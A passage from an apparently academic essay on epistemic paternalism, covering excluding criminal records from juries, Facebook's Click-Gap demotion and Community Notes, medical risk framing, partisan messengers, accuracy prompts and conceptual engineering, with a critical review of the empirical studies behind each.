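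This shows that a record influences jurors, but not that it influences them too much. A past car theft is presumably better evidence of car theft than a past assault is, and jurors responded accordingly. Showing that they overweight records would require knowing the correct ratio, which is hard to work out. The police tend to look first at people with records, so innocent defendants are more likely to have one than other innocent people are. The correct ratio in court is therefore lower than reoffending rates suggest, which makes overweighting more plausible. But the condition above requires the ratio jurors use to exceed the square of the correct ratio, and these experiments don't establish that it does.

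Real trials give some further support. Eisenberg and Hans (2009), in *Taking a Stand on Taking the Stand*, studied more than 300 criminal trials in four large American counties. They found that juries who knew about a defendant's criminal record seemed to rely on it to convict when the other evidence would not normally have been enough. Overweighting the record would probably do the most damage in these cases, but they are also the cases in which a sensible juror would let a modest extra piece of evidence decide the verdict. The study was observational, so cases with and without a known record may also have differed in other ways.

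The same study points to a problem with withholding a defendant's record. A defendant who testifies risks having old convictions come out, because the rules let prosecutors use some of them to attack a witness's honesty. In the study, 60 percent of defendants without a record testified, compared with 45 percent of those with one. Jurors may well wonder why a defendant stays silent. *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001) says exclusion rules "blindfold" jurors, but jurors can still guess at what they aren't told. If they suspect a record anyway, withholding it does not leave them at the 75 percent in the example.

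The engineer may also have the flaw. American courts apply the rules of evidence more loosely when a judge decides a case alone, as if judges could be trusted with evidence that juries could not. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, found that judges too had trouble ignoring several kinds of inadmissible information, including a plaintiff's past conviction. This suggests that whoever decides a case should not also decide what to exclude. It doesn't count against keeping such information from juries.

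On balance, jurors do use criminal records in ways the law forbids, and telling them not to does not reliably stop them. Their beliefs would plausibly be more accurate without the records, especially when the convictions are old or minor, but this is less well established than philosophers writing on the subject tend to assume. Fairness to defendants also gives courts a reason to withhold the records, and it may outweigh any complaint that jurors have. Kitsik suggests that courts could teach jurors about their biases instead of withholding the records.

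### Demoting posts in a news feed

Social media companies also control which evidence people see, but for far more people and on every subject. An algorithm ranks the posts in Facebook's feed, so the company can rank a post lower instead of deleting it. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (Rosen and Lyons, 2019), an announcement by two Facebook executives, describes this as part of a strategy the company had followed since 2016. Facebook removed posts that broke its rules, reduced the spread of poor but permitted posts, and informed people by adding context to what they saw.

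The announcement introduced a ranking signal called Click-Gap. It uses a map of the internet on which websites with many links to and from other sites are near the centre and websites with few links are at the edge. Click-Gap identifies sites that get far more clicks from Facebook than expected from their place on the map. Such a site may be doing well on Facebook without having earned any standing elsewhere, which Facebook took as a sign of low quality.

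In *Click‑Gap, paternalism, and tech giants’ relationships with their users*, Donohue (2023) explains the idea slightly differently, as a comparison between clicks from inside and outside Facebook. Readers reach *The New York Times* in many ways, so its gap is small. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that runs online influence operations, designed its articles to spread on Facebook, and few people found them any other way. On either description, the signal is only a proxy for accuracy, so a false story on a well-connected site passes, while an accurate newsletter that found its readers through Facebook may not. Donohue accepts that Click-Gap may favour mainstream outlets over small ones.

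Demoting a post is milder than a judge excluding evidence from a jury, because people can still find the post by scrolling or searching. It is closer to moving unhealthy food to a lower shelf. But demotion works only because people mostly read what is near the top, and many will never see the post or learn that the platform demoted it.

### Exposure and belief

Defenders of demotion often cite evidence about other measures. *Epistemic Paternalism Online* (Castro, Pham and Rubel, 2020) supports Click-Gap by noting that the sharing of fake news on Facebook fell by roughly 75 percent after an earlier policy, a November 2016 ban on advertisements that contained or promoted fake news. Donohue cites a 2019 study by Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu, which found that engagement with false stories fell on Facebook after 2016 but continued to rise on Twitter. The study's data stop in July 2018, nine months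 before Click-Gap began.

Both figures also measure what people shared or engaged with, not what they believed. Other things being equal, fewer people believe a story if fewer see it, but belief could fall much less than exposure. Some people who would have seen the story would not have believed it, and others already believe it or will hear it from a friend. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argue that commentators wrongly assume that average exposure to problematic content is high and that algorithms are largely responsible for it. If the average user sees few false stories, demotion can't improve the average user's beliefs much, though it might still help the minority who see many.

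*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) reports a related experiment from the 2020 US presidential election. Facebook reduced how much 23,377 consenting users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on several attitudes or on belief in false claims. The experiment didn't test demoting false news, and a few months may be too short to undo beliefs people have held for years. Still, it shows that a platform can substantially change what people see without measurably changing what they believe.

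### Whether users have a complaint

Castro and colleagues think Click-Gap is a permissible form of epistemic paternalism. On their definition, someone is epistemically paternalistic toward another person if they act regardless of what they think that person wants, and just because they judge that the act may make that person epistemically better off. The definition doesn't require interference, because people can be paternalistic without limiting anyone's freedom. For example, a mother is being paternalistic if she buys her newly independent son a smoke alarm that he would have refused if asked.

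To decide whether a change to a platform is permissible, Castro and colleagues ask whether it exposes anyone to treatment that they could reasonably reject. Their first example is a 2012 experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For a week, without telling them, Facebook filtered emotionally positive posts from some users' feeds and negative posts from others' to see whether moods spread. Castro and colleagues think this was wrong mainly because Facebook used these people for research without giving them a chance to agree to it.

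Castro and colleagues argue that Click-Gap is different because it doesn't use anyone. It affects users who would have liked to see more fake news, but it doesn't need their participation to work. Users can still post what they like and follow whom they like. Their autonomy doesn't suffer either, since people generally want accurate beliefs and would not, on reflection, endorse beliefs based on misinformation. Publishers of fake news lose some readers but remain free to make their case honestly. Since fake news also contributes to harm, such as people refusing vaccines, Castro and colleagues conclude that Facebook is obligated, not just permitted, to adopt policies of this kind.

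Donohue objects that the argument about autonomy would justify too much. If it is enough that people would endorse the resulting beliefs on reflection, then a platform could increase its users' autonomy by showing them only true statements that it chose. Donohue argues that limiting someone's access to diverse opinions may wrong them even if the opinions are false, because what they read is partly their decision.

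Donohue also denies that Click-Gap is paternalistic. Under Castro and colleagues' definition, the company must act only because it wants to improve its users' beliefs, and Facebook probably also wanted to make money and avoid bad publicity. Donohue regards this as a defect in the definition. If a company's ethics committee wanted to avoid paternalism, the easiest way would be to stop caring about users and make the same change out of self-interest, which is absurd advice. Castro and colleagues could reply that they never told anyone to avoid paternalism, since they think it is often justified. Donohue anticipates this reply and asks why it would then matter whether Click-Gap is paternalistic.

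Donohue's test is whether someone makes a decision that isn't theirs to make. A mother may insist that her son wear a coat in freezing weather, but she normally has no business choosing its colour, even if she is thinking only of his good. Donohue calls the decisions a person is entitled to make their "sphere of legitimate agency". Donohue argues that decisions about how to arrange Facebook's feed belong partly to the company, partly to its users and partly to society, because the platform is large enough to influence what whole societies think, people depend on it for things they cannot get elsewhere, and users helped to build it.

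Users therefore have no special complaint against Click-Gap, because the feed was no more theirs before it than after. Their complaint is against the whole arrangement, in which the company decides alone. Donohue doubts that each user has a right to opt out of a measure against misinformation, since this could defeat its purpose, and thinks that regulators or elected officials may need a say. This seems right but incomplete. A juror knows that the court is withholding evidence under public rules that come from a legislature, whereas Facebook's users could not find out exactly how the company ranked the posts in their feeds.

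### What platforms do in 2026

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since moved away from this kind of demotion. In March 2023, it stopped using a signal for broadly untrusted news publishers. Its *Content Distribution Guidelines* show that in July 2025 it removed the guideline on Click-Gap and thirteen others, including those on sensational health posts and websites with little original content. Meta gave no reason for removing the Click-Gap guideline.

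Meta still reduces the spread of problematic or low-quality posts for everyone, according to its *Types of Content We Demote*. It also personalises some demotion, making borderline posts less visible to people who prefer not to see them, which comes closer to asking them. Under its *Fact-Checked Misinformation* policy, Meta still demotes posts that independent fact-checkers have rated false, altered or partly false. Posts that its systems only predict to be misinformation may also appear lower while they await review. The policy has an exception for the United States, where Meta replaced fact-checking with Community Notes in 2025.

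Community Notes are short comments that volunteers write and attach to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and the post keeps its place in the feed. Meta has replaced fact-checking with these notes in the United States, so it has largely stopped hiding doubtful claims there and now adds information to some of them. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Meta began testing notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America and said it hoped to end fact-checking there too. Meta's oversight board, which the company funds to review its decisions, objected that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work and could not replace fact-checking.

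Meta's case for Community Notes, as reported in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026), is that the program has 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, and that more than 200 million Americans saw a note in July alone. But that is only about one published note for every 28 contributors. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on just 3 percent of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. As with demotion, these figures measure what people saw, not whether anyone changed their mind.

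### Spillovers

The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argued in 2025 that withholding evidence may leave people worse off as believers even if it brings them closer to the truth on the question the engineer had in mind, because the same evidence bears on other questions. Joshi calls these side effects epistemic spillovers, by analogy with a factory that makes good computers but poisons the river.

In Joshi's example, Mustard knows that Wadsworth murdered Green, who had found out about Wadsworth's insurance fraud. Mustard wants Peacock to believe this too. Someone saw Green's former wife, Scarlett, leaving the house on the evening of the murder. Mustard doesn't mention this, because Peacock knows about the bitter divorce and would give the sighting too much weight. Peacock concludes that Wadsworth did it. But Peacock knows, and Mustard doesn't, that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling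 debts. Had Peacock heard about the sighting, she would have realised that Scarlett was involved in the fraud. Mustard's omission helped her reach the truth about the murderer but kept her from discovering Scarlett's involvement.

To avoid the spillover, Mustard would have needed to know everything relevant that Peacock knew, and expertise about the murder couldn't give him that. Knowing this much about one person is hard, and it is much harder with a whole population. Joshi notes that people who are very active in politics tend to be worse at judging what their opponents think, and they are perhaps the most likely to want to correct others. Expertise can also be too narrow. A climate scientist may know how a finding bears on global warming but not how it bears on energy prices or employment. If the scientist withholds the finding and ignores those other questions, the public may end up with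 false beliefs about them. Taking them into account would require the scientist to make judgments outside the field.

Spillovers can also be good, but Joshi argues that removing evidence will usually do more harm than good on other questions, because people are generally fairly reliable at seeing what new evidence supports, even if they misjudge it on particular questions. Joshi adds that someone who withholds evidence bears some responsibility for the harm that follows, and that good side effects do not remove that responsibility. The claim about reliability is plausible for true evidence such as the sighting, but less plausible for the false stories that platforms demote, since a false premise will often mislead people on other questions too. However, a platform that uses a proxy like Click-Gap inevitably demotes some true stories as well.

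The best reply to Joshi is to withhold evidence only in narrow settings, and Joshi largely accepts it. In a criminal trial, one question matters far more than any other. A more accurate verdict is worth having even if jurors end up with a mistaken view of the defendant's general character, and they can look up whatever they like once the trial is over. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, reaches a similar position by considering what people are curious about. Hiding an unreliable book about the Vietnam War from a library visitor who wants to learn about the war may not help her. Her interests may shift as she reads, perhaps to some side of the war for which the bad book would have been a good place to start, and you could only find out by talking to her. Jurors can't change the subject in this way, because the court has set the question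 they must answer.

Even a trial doesn't remove spillovers entirely. Suppose the police identified a burglary suspect within an hour because they had his fingerprints on file from an earlier conviction. If jurors don't learn about the conviction, they may wonder how the police found him so fast and conclude that there was other strong evidence against him. Withholding the conviction would then push them towards a guilty verdict, which is the error it was meant to prevent. A judge who knows the whole case can often foresee this and, for example, have the lawyers agree on a neutral account of how the police found him.

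A news feed has none of these safeguards. Nobody has fixed the question, the readers know very different things, and the filtering never stops. Click-Gap also judged whole websites rather than single claims. A small site might publish nonsense about vaccines and also be the only one to report that the local hospital is about to close. Demoting it might improve its readers' beliefs about vaccines but leave them ignorant about the hospital. Castro and colleagues would not count this loss, because by their standard people are better off if, on a particular question, they improve in some respect and get worse in none. Demoting individual stories that fact-checkers have found to be false avoids most of this problem, but it is slower and needs more fact-checkers than there are.

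## Steering attention and trust by presentation

An engineer can also leave the evidence alone and change how it reaches people. A doctor can choose the wording, a campaign can choose who speaks, and a platform can remind people about accuracy just before they share news. Choices of wording and speaker push people towards a particular answer, so they improve beliefs only if the engineer has picked the right one. A reminder about accuracy needn't favour any answer, but it works only if people can tell what is accurate once they think about it.

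### Framing a medical risk

A doctor who says "99 percent survive" instead of "1 percent die" assumes that patients won't convert one figure into the other before reacting. Barbara McNeil and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). They asked 238 patients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some people read the chances of living after each treatment, and others read the chances of dying. In all three groups, people who read the chances of living found surgery substantially more attractive, relative to radiation, than people who read the chances of dying.

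Amos Tversky, one of McNeil's co-authors, and Daniel Kahneman published some of the figures in 1986. The participants read statistics like these, in terms of either survivors or deaths:

| Out of 100 patients | Alive after the treatment | Alive after one year | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

Eighteen percent of people who read about survivors chose radiation, compared with 44 percent of those who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that radiation removes the risk of dying during treatment, and that a fall from 10 deaths to none impresses people more than a rise from 90 survivors to 100.

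The physicians were susceptible too. A doctor who first learned about an operation from a table of survival rates may think more highly of it than one who learned about it from a table of deaths. The doctor in the example may therefore be passing on the effect of someone else's frame. McNeil and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the doctor's, suggesting that physicians and patients who know about these effects could make less biased decisions.

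Later research supports the effect more strongly for imagined choices than for real ones. In 2003 Annette Moxey and colleagues reviewed experiments on how doctors describe treatments, and found that people were about one and a half times as likely to prefer surgery when they read survival figures. The effect was less convincing in the better studies and in studies of actual decisions. In 2011 Elie Akl and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of several kinds of framing in health messages, with more than 16,000 participants, and concluded that framing may have little if any consistent effect on what people do about their health.

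Most of these studies also measured choices rather than beliefs. A patient might choose surgery because the danger feels less frightening, without believing it is any smaller. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier came closer to measuring belief in 2020. They told some British and American participants that 999 people out of 1,000 have no severe side effects from a vaccine, and told others that one person in 1,000 does. Participants given the first wording viewed the vaccine's safety more favourably. But the participants already supported vaccination, so we can't conclude that the wording would persuade people who distrust vaccines.

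Researchers usually ask for an answer straight after people read the figures, so it's also unclear how long the effect lasts. This may not matter to the doctor, who needs the patient to agree only once, but it matters a good deal to a health department that wants people to keep believing a vaccine is safe after their neighbours tell them otherwise.

### Whether the frame leads to the right answer

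It is hard to say which of McNeil's participants chose correctly. Surgery gives a patient a better chance of being alive in five years, but radiation gives a better chance of being alive next year. Someone who wants to see a grandchild born in the spring could sensibly choose radiation. More people choose surgery when the outcomes are described in terms of survival, but the figures alone don't make surgery the right choice for all of them.

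Even when each patient has a right answer, a frame that favours the usual answer can do harm. Suppose an operation is right for 70 patients out of 100, given their health and what they want from treatment. After a neutral description, 60 of these 70 accept the operation, and so do 10 of the 30 for whom it is wrong. So 80 of the 100 patients choose correctly.

Now suppose the doctor uses a favourable frame with everyone, and half of the 30 patients who would have refused now accept. Of those 30, 10 should have accepted and 20 were right to refuse. The frame corrects 5 of the first group and misleads 10 of the second, so the number of patients who choose correctly falls by 5, to 75. This happens because the frame only affects patients who would have refused, and most of them were right to refuse, even though the operation was right for most patients overall.

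A doctor who knows the patient well can avoid this problem by using the frame only when the operation is right for that patient. A hospital that prints the same leaflet for everyone can't tailor the frame this way, so it would need to know why people refuse, and the most direct way to find out is to ask them. Framing experiments rarely help because they measure how many people change their answer because of the frame, not how many of those people end up with the right one.

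### Messengers from one's own party

In 2020 the philosopher Robin McKenna discussed another way to help people reach true beliefs on questions that divide political parties. As Kitsik summarizes it, people hear the evidence from members of their own party. The assumption is that people listen more readily to their own side, partly because they trust it more and partly because accepting what it says doesn't feel disloyal. McKenna points out that such methods need not involve deceiving people or withholding information from them, as a judge does from a jury.

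Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tried something similar with advertisements about climate change. According to a summary of their 2021 paper in The Journalist's Resource, the campaign ran for a month in summer 2019 in two politically competitive congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia. The speakers were an evangelical climate scientist, a retired Air Force general, a former Republican congressman and the Republican president of a think tank. The general explained that rising seas were affecting at least 19 military bases.

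The researchers randomly chose which ZIP codes would get the advertisements. They surveyed 1,600 people beforehand and a different 1,600 people afterwards, half of them from the ZIP codes with advertisements, where people received about seven videos on average. The second survey included 540 Republicans and 418 Democrats, who gave these answers:

| Percentage who agreed | Republicans, no advertisements | Republicans, advertisements | Democrats, no advertisements | Democrats, advertisements |
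|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33 | 40 | 87 | 93 |
| Humans cause it | 19 | 29 | 76 | 85 |
| It will harm future generations | 25 | 41 | Not given | Not given |

This is better evidence about improving beliefs than most framing studies provide, because the researchers asked about beliefs and the advertisements had to compete with everything else in people's feeds. The answers the advertisements moved people towards are also well established. But the samples were modest. If the Republicans divided evenly between the two groups, the simple margin of error on each difference is about 8 percentage points, and accounting for the selection of whole ZIP codes instead of individuals would probably widen it. The 7-point difference on whether global warming is real is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the 10- and 16-point differences are more convincing. The researchers didn't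 measure how long any of these effects lasted.

The experiment also doesn't show that the choice of messenger was responsible. People in the other ZIP codes saw no climate advertisements, so the facts about military bases might have worked just as well coming from a Democrat. Testing this would require giving people the same script from different speakers. The Democrats' answers suggest some caution too, because their differences of 6 and 9 points were nearly as large as the Republicans' on the same questions, although Republicans accounted for most of the overall effect, according to the paper.

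Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire*, reanalysed the data to find out whether the advertisements affected some people differently. They fitted one model to people in the advertising group and another to people outside it. Each model used 11 characteristics, such as age and ethnicity, to predict whether a person would say global warming was happening. The difference between the two predictions was the expected effect of the advertisements on that person. Among the tenth of people with the most favourable expected effects, belief was 64 points higher with advertisements than without. Among the tenth with the least favourable, it was 45 points lower. Harinen and colleagues concluded that the campaign backfired among white, middle-aged people.

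These figures are probably much too large. Harinen and colleagues drew each sample with replacement, so the same person could appear several times, and only then set some entries aside for testing. On average, more than half the entries in a test set would have belonged to people who were also in the training set, so the test partly checked the models against answers already used to build them.

Harinen and colleagues' simpler regressions avoid this problem and give milder results. The advertisements raised belief by 23 points among people aged 18 to 24 and by a similar amount among Black respondents. They made almost no difference among white respondents as a whole. Belief was 6 points lower among people aged 45 to 54 and 8 points lower among those aged 55 to 64, but these groups were small. So the advertisements probably worked better on some people than on others, but the evidence that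 they made anyone's beliefs less accurate is weak.

A 2021 survey experiment by Sophia Pink and colleagues makes the comparison that the climate study lacks. They showed each of 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement of the COVID-19 vaccine by leading Republicans, an endorsement by leading Democrats, or neutral material. Intentions to get vaccinated were 7 percent higher among those who saw the Republican endorsement than among those who saw the Democratic one, and about 6 percent higher than among those who saw neither. But the experiment measured intentions, and the effect seemed to come from people's impression of what Republican politicians wanted them to do. Someone could decide to get vaccinated for that reason without believing the vaccine was any safer.

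An engineer can use a messenger, like a frame, to promote any answer, true or false. A general whom people trust about rising seas could persuade them of something false on the same subject. The choice of messenger can also mislead people about other subjects. A campaign looks for the rare party members who agree with it, and viewers who see four of them in a month may come to a truer belief about the climate but wrongly think that their party's leaders have changed their minds. The campaign could prevent this by having the speakers mention that most of their colleagues disagree, but this would probably make them less persuasive.

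### Reminding people about accuracy

Accuracy prompts are short reminders to think about whether news is true. They rest on the assumption that most people care about sharing only accurate news, but that social media distracts them with other things, such as pleasing their friends. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) argue for this view in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*.

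In a simplified version of their model, the appeal of sharing a story is

aA + pP,

where A is how accurate the story seems, P is how well it suits the person's politics, and a and p are how much the person cares about each. Someone may care a great deal about accuracy and still share a story that seems false, because they are attending only to politics, so that the first term drops out. A reminder brings it back. If people simply didn't care about accuracy, a would be close to zero and a reminder would do nothing.

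Pennycook and colleagues first showed 1,015 Americans 36 real headlines, half of them true. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would consider sharing it. Participants rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but were only 6 points more likely to consider sharing them. One false headline claimed that the authorities had arrested more than 500 members of a "migrant caravan" with suicide vests. About 16 percent of Republicans thought it was accurate, but 51 percent said they would consider sharing it.

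In the next experiments, some participants first judged the accuracy of a single non-political headline. The researchers told them this was a pretest for another study, so they didn't know its purpose was to affect their later answers. They then said how likely they were to share each of 24 other headlines. They were less willing to share false headlines than people who had not judged a headline first, and about equally willing to share true ones. This happened in samples of 727 and 780 people, and again in a more representative sample of 1,268.

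In a further experiment with 710 people, participants judged the accuracy of every headline just before deciding whether to share it. Pennycook and colleagues estimated that inattention explained 51 percent of the willingness to share false headlines, because that portion disappeared once people had considered accuracy. Another 33 percent came from people who thought the headlines were true, and 16 percent from people who would share them knowing that they were false. A reminder can help only with inattention. It gives no new information to people who sincerely believe a false story, or to those who knowingly share one to cause trouble.

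### How large the effect is

Reports of accuracy prompts often give the change in discernment, which is people's willingness to share true headlines minus their willingness to share false ones. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 relevant experiments that their group had run between 2017 and 2020, including unpublished ones, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share was as follows:

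| | False headlines | True headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a prompt | 0.341 | 0.396 | 0.055 |
| With a prompt | 0.309 | 0.404 | 0.095 |

Discernment rose by about 72 percent, but it started close to zero. People's willingness to share false headlines fell by only about a tenth, so most people who would have shared a false headline would still have shared it after a prompt.

Independent researchers found a smaller effect. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated a 2020 experiment in which a prompt had nearly tripled discernment about COVID-19 headlines. They found no significant effect in their first 701 participants. They then recruited 882 more, as they had planned to do if the first attempt failed, and the effect became significant but was about half the original size. In the original experiment, people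 became more willing to share true headlines, whereas in the replication they became less willing to share false ones. Both changes raise discernment, but only the second reduces the spread of false news.

Researchers also disagree about whether the prompts work on political conservatives, who share more false news on average. *Why do people share false political information online*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, mentions a reanalysis suggesting that the prompts are ineffective for them. Pennycook and Rand found no significant difference by party or ideology in their more representative samples. In their samples from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the prompts worked less well for Republicans but still had some effect. Pennycook and Rand reasonably trust the representative samples more, but both conclusions come from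 people with an established position in the dispute.

Attentiveness seems to matter more than party. In eight of Pennycook and Rand's experiments, the prompts had no significant effect on the participants, about a third of the total, who failed most of the attention checks. This is a problem for a method that works through attention, since people scrolling through a feed are probably less attentive than people taking a paid survey.

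*Toward a mechanistic understanding of false news sharing* (Gollwitzer, Tump and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods and found that warning labels and media literacy tips substantially improved the quality of what people shared, while accuracy prompts had "only subtle benefits". In its model of how people reached their decisions, warning labels changed which way people leaned at the start, and the tips made them process the news better and decide more cautiously. The labels tell people about a particular story and the tips tell them how to judge stories in general, so the more open methods in this comparison were also the more effective ones.

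Researchers can strengthen a prompt by making it favour an answer. In *Good news or bad news?* (2025), high school students read a reminder that positive stories are more likely to be misinformation. They became much less willing to share false stories, but also slightly less willing to share true ones. This prompt has the same weakness as the favourable description of an operation, because it discourages people from sharing good news that is true.

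### Prompts in real feeds

Pennycook and colleagues also tried a prompt on Twitter. They privately messaged 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy, and asked each whether one non-political headline was accurate. Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sources these users shared rose by 0.007 from 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1 where Fox News scored 0.39 and *The New York Times* 0.93. This is an increase of about 2 percent, or nearly 5 percent counting only the days on which users would have posted anything. The researchers couldn't tell who had read the message, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

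The largest tests used advertisements. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports one that Meta's researchers ran on 33 million American Facebook users. Over three weeks, half of these users saw an average of about three accuracy prompts in place of ordinary advertisements. The prompts were tips for thinking critically, a nine-second video, or a message that most Americans care about accuracy. In the hour after the first prompt, users who had shared misinformation the week before were 2.6 percent less likely to share any than similar users who saw ordinary advertisements. This is a relative reduction, so of every 1,000 such users who would have shared misinformation in that hour, about 974 still did.

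The prompts had no detectable effect on the 93.5 percent of users who had shared no misinformation the week before and so had little to reduce. They had no detectable effect on anyone over the full three weeks. A single prompt's effect probably doesn't last much longer than the visit in which someone sees it.

More frequent prompts did somewhat better on Twitter. In three experiments with 75,763 active users who had recently shared questionable content, Lin and Pennycook report that about three prompts a day reduced the sharing of such content by 3.7 percent, or by an estimated 6.3 percent among users who saw at least one. The effect didn't fade over the campaigns, which lasted 8 to 22 days and used 50 different videos to keep people from learning to ignore them. Because the prompts continued throughout, this doesn't show that users formed a lasting habit. The prompts had no significant effect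 in a fourth experiment, on 81,290 users who had not recently shared low-quality news.

Lin and Pennycook argue that small effects can still be worthwhile on a platform with millions of users, because a person who doesn't share a false story also prevents their followers from sharing it. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. A platform would also have to keep prompting people indefinitely, and users might reasonably come to find the prompts more annoying than a fact-check.

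### Sharing is not believing

Nearly all of this research measures what people share rather than what they believe. In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (2023), more than 34,000 participants saw true and false headlines about COVID-19. One group judged whether the headlines were accurate, another said whether they would share them, and a third answered the sharing question after an accuracy prompt. The prompt reduced intended sharing of false headlines by about 9 percent. But the people who saw it didn't also judge the headlines' accuracy, so the comparison can't show whether the prompt changed what anyone believed.

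Pennycook and colleagues' account gives little reason to expect a prompt to replace people's false beliefs with true ones. They think people can already tell that many false headlines are false but fail to use this knowledge when they share. On this view, a prompt helps people act on a belief they have or could easily form.

Some experiments measure belief directly. *Combating misinformation*, a study of 33,233 Americans, compared nine methods in the same setting, including accuracy prompts, and found that a wide variety of them could improve both how well people judged headlines and what they were willing to share. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023), Steve Rathje and colleagues paid people for correct judgments about political headlines. The payments improved accuracy and reduced partisan bias by about 30 percent, mostly because people became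 more willing to accept true news that suited the other party. This shows that motivation affects what people say they believe. But payment is a much stronger and more open influence than a reminder, and it may partly change what people are willing to admit rather than what they think.

The difference between sharing and believing also affects whether accuracy prompts are paternalistic. A prompt isn't paternalistic if the platform shows it to you only so that your followers will see less false news, because the platform isn't acting for your epistemic good. Even if the platform also wants you to attend to accuracy for your own sake, a prompt is harder to reasonably object to than the doctor's wording, because it leaves you to decide what is true.

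## Changing the concepts people think with

An engineer can also change the concepts people use to think about the evidence. People might think more accurately if they stopped using a word that tends to bring a false idea to mind. Spreading a word that draws attention to something important might help people notice it. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering. In the introduction to Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett's *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), Herman Cappelen describes it as assessing people's concepts or words, proposing better ones, and trying to get the better ones into use. Readers can accept or ignore a proposal. Getting a new concept into use is harder, and at this stage engineers may start to change how people think without consulting them.

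### Concepts as stored information

Philosophers use "concept" in several senses. The most relevant here comes from cognitive science, and the philosopher Edouard Machery has spelled it out. In this sense, as Fischer (2020) explains in *Conceptual control*, your concept of a tomato is a body of information about tomatoes that you keep in long-term memory and retrieve by default, meaning quickly, automatically and in every context. It may include typical features, remembered examples and rough theories about how things work.

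Much of what people know about a thing is not part of their concept of it. *Conceptual Revision in Action* (Landes and Reuter, 2025) gives the example of France, whose longest land border is with Brazil because French Guiana is part of France. You may know this, but it probably doesn't come to mind when you read "France", though Paris or the French flag might.

Default information affects what people infer because it comes to mind before they have time to think. Experiments show that a single word can activate the typical features of a thing within a quarter of a second. People who hear "tomato" assume it is red, and people who hear "secretary" tend to assume the person is a woman. Speakers rely on this, so they mention a tomato's colour only if it is unusual. Relying on defaults saves a lot of time, but it misleads people when the stored information is false.

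Cappelen is interested instead in what words mean in a public language, and thinks this depends partly on a word's history and on the world outside speakers' heads. Most speakers could therefore be wrong about what one of their own words applies to. If Cappelen is right, "planet" may already exclude Pluto, whatever most people think. *Content internalism and conceptual engineering* (Pollock, 2020) attributes to Cappelen the theses that the mechanisms of meaning change are too complex for anyone to grasp and that the process is largely beyond our control. But someone who wants to improve other people's beliefs can mostly leave this dispute aside, because what people infer depends on what comes to mind when they hear a word, even if that isn't what the word means.

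### Changing what people infer

"Boche" is an old slur for Germans. The philosopher Robert Brandom argued in 1994 that using the word commits a speaker to inferring that someone is cruel from their being German, so anyone who rejects the inference should avoid the word. This is advice for people who already reject the stereotype. Trying to get the word out of circulation so that other people stop making the inference too is cognitive engineering.

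Kitsik describes the hope behind such projects as being that guidelines and social pressure will change how people talk, and that this will gradually change the concepts they use in private. A person without a rude word for Germans can still believe that they are cruel, but the stereotype might come to mind less easily, which would already be an improvement.

Many people who oppose slurs have no such theory. They object because slurs insult people, and they want the insults to stop. Their opposition isn't paternalistic towards the speakers, since they aim to protect someone else, and it needn't be cognitive engineering either.

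Machery proposes that biologists stop talking about innateness altogether. He thinks that the everyday concept bundles together three ideas: that a trait is typical of a species, that its development is fixed, and that it has a function. A trait can fit one of these ideas without fitting the others. For example, every adult male of a songbird species may sing the same song, although a chick raised in silence never learns to sing it properly. A biologist who calls the song innate because it is typical may then wrongly conclude that upbringing makes no difference. Machery argues that biologists still draw such unreliable inferences without noticing, even though they believe they are using a technical concept that avoids them.

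Sometimes the concept is fine but people use it in a way that distorts it. Rachel Fraser discusses metaphors such as "Germany is raping Brazil!", said during a football match. A team that loses badly has been humiliated and perhaps should have put up more of a fight, but nobody has done it a serious injustice. Fraser argues that such metaphors make it easier and more socially acceptable to think of rape victims in the same way, and harder to draw the correct inference that someone has done them a serious injustice.

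This could plausibly work because, according to Fischer, people build their stereotypes from what they hear as well as what they see, so hearing a word often enough alongside words with bad associations could change what it brings to mind. But football fans also know that football is not rape, and how much the associations of one carry over to the other is an empirical question.

Fischer and Paul Engelhardt have some direct evidence that wording can affect judgment in this way. In its ordinary sense, "see" suggests that the thing seen is in front of you, but it can also just mean "know", as in "I see your point". They had people read sentences such as these:

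- Joe sees the problems that lie ahead.
- Jack sees the problems he left behind.

Readers took longer to read endings like the second one, and their pupils widened more, as if they expected the problems to be in front of Jack. The position of the problems shouldn't matter if readers took "sees" to mean only "knows".

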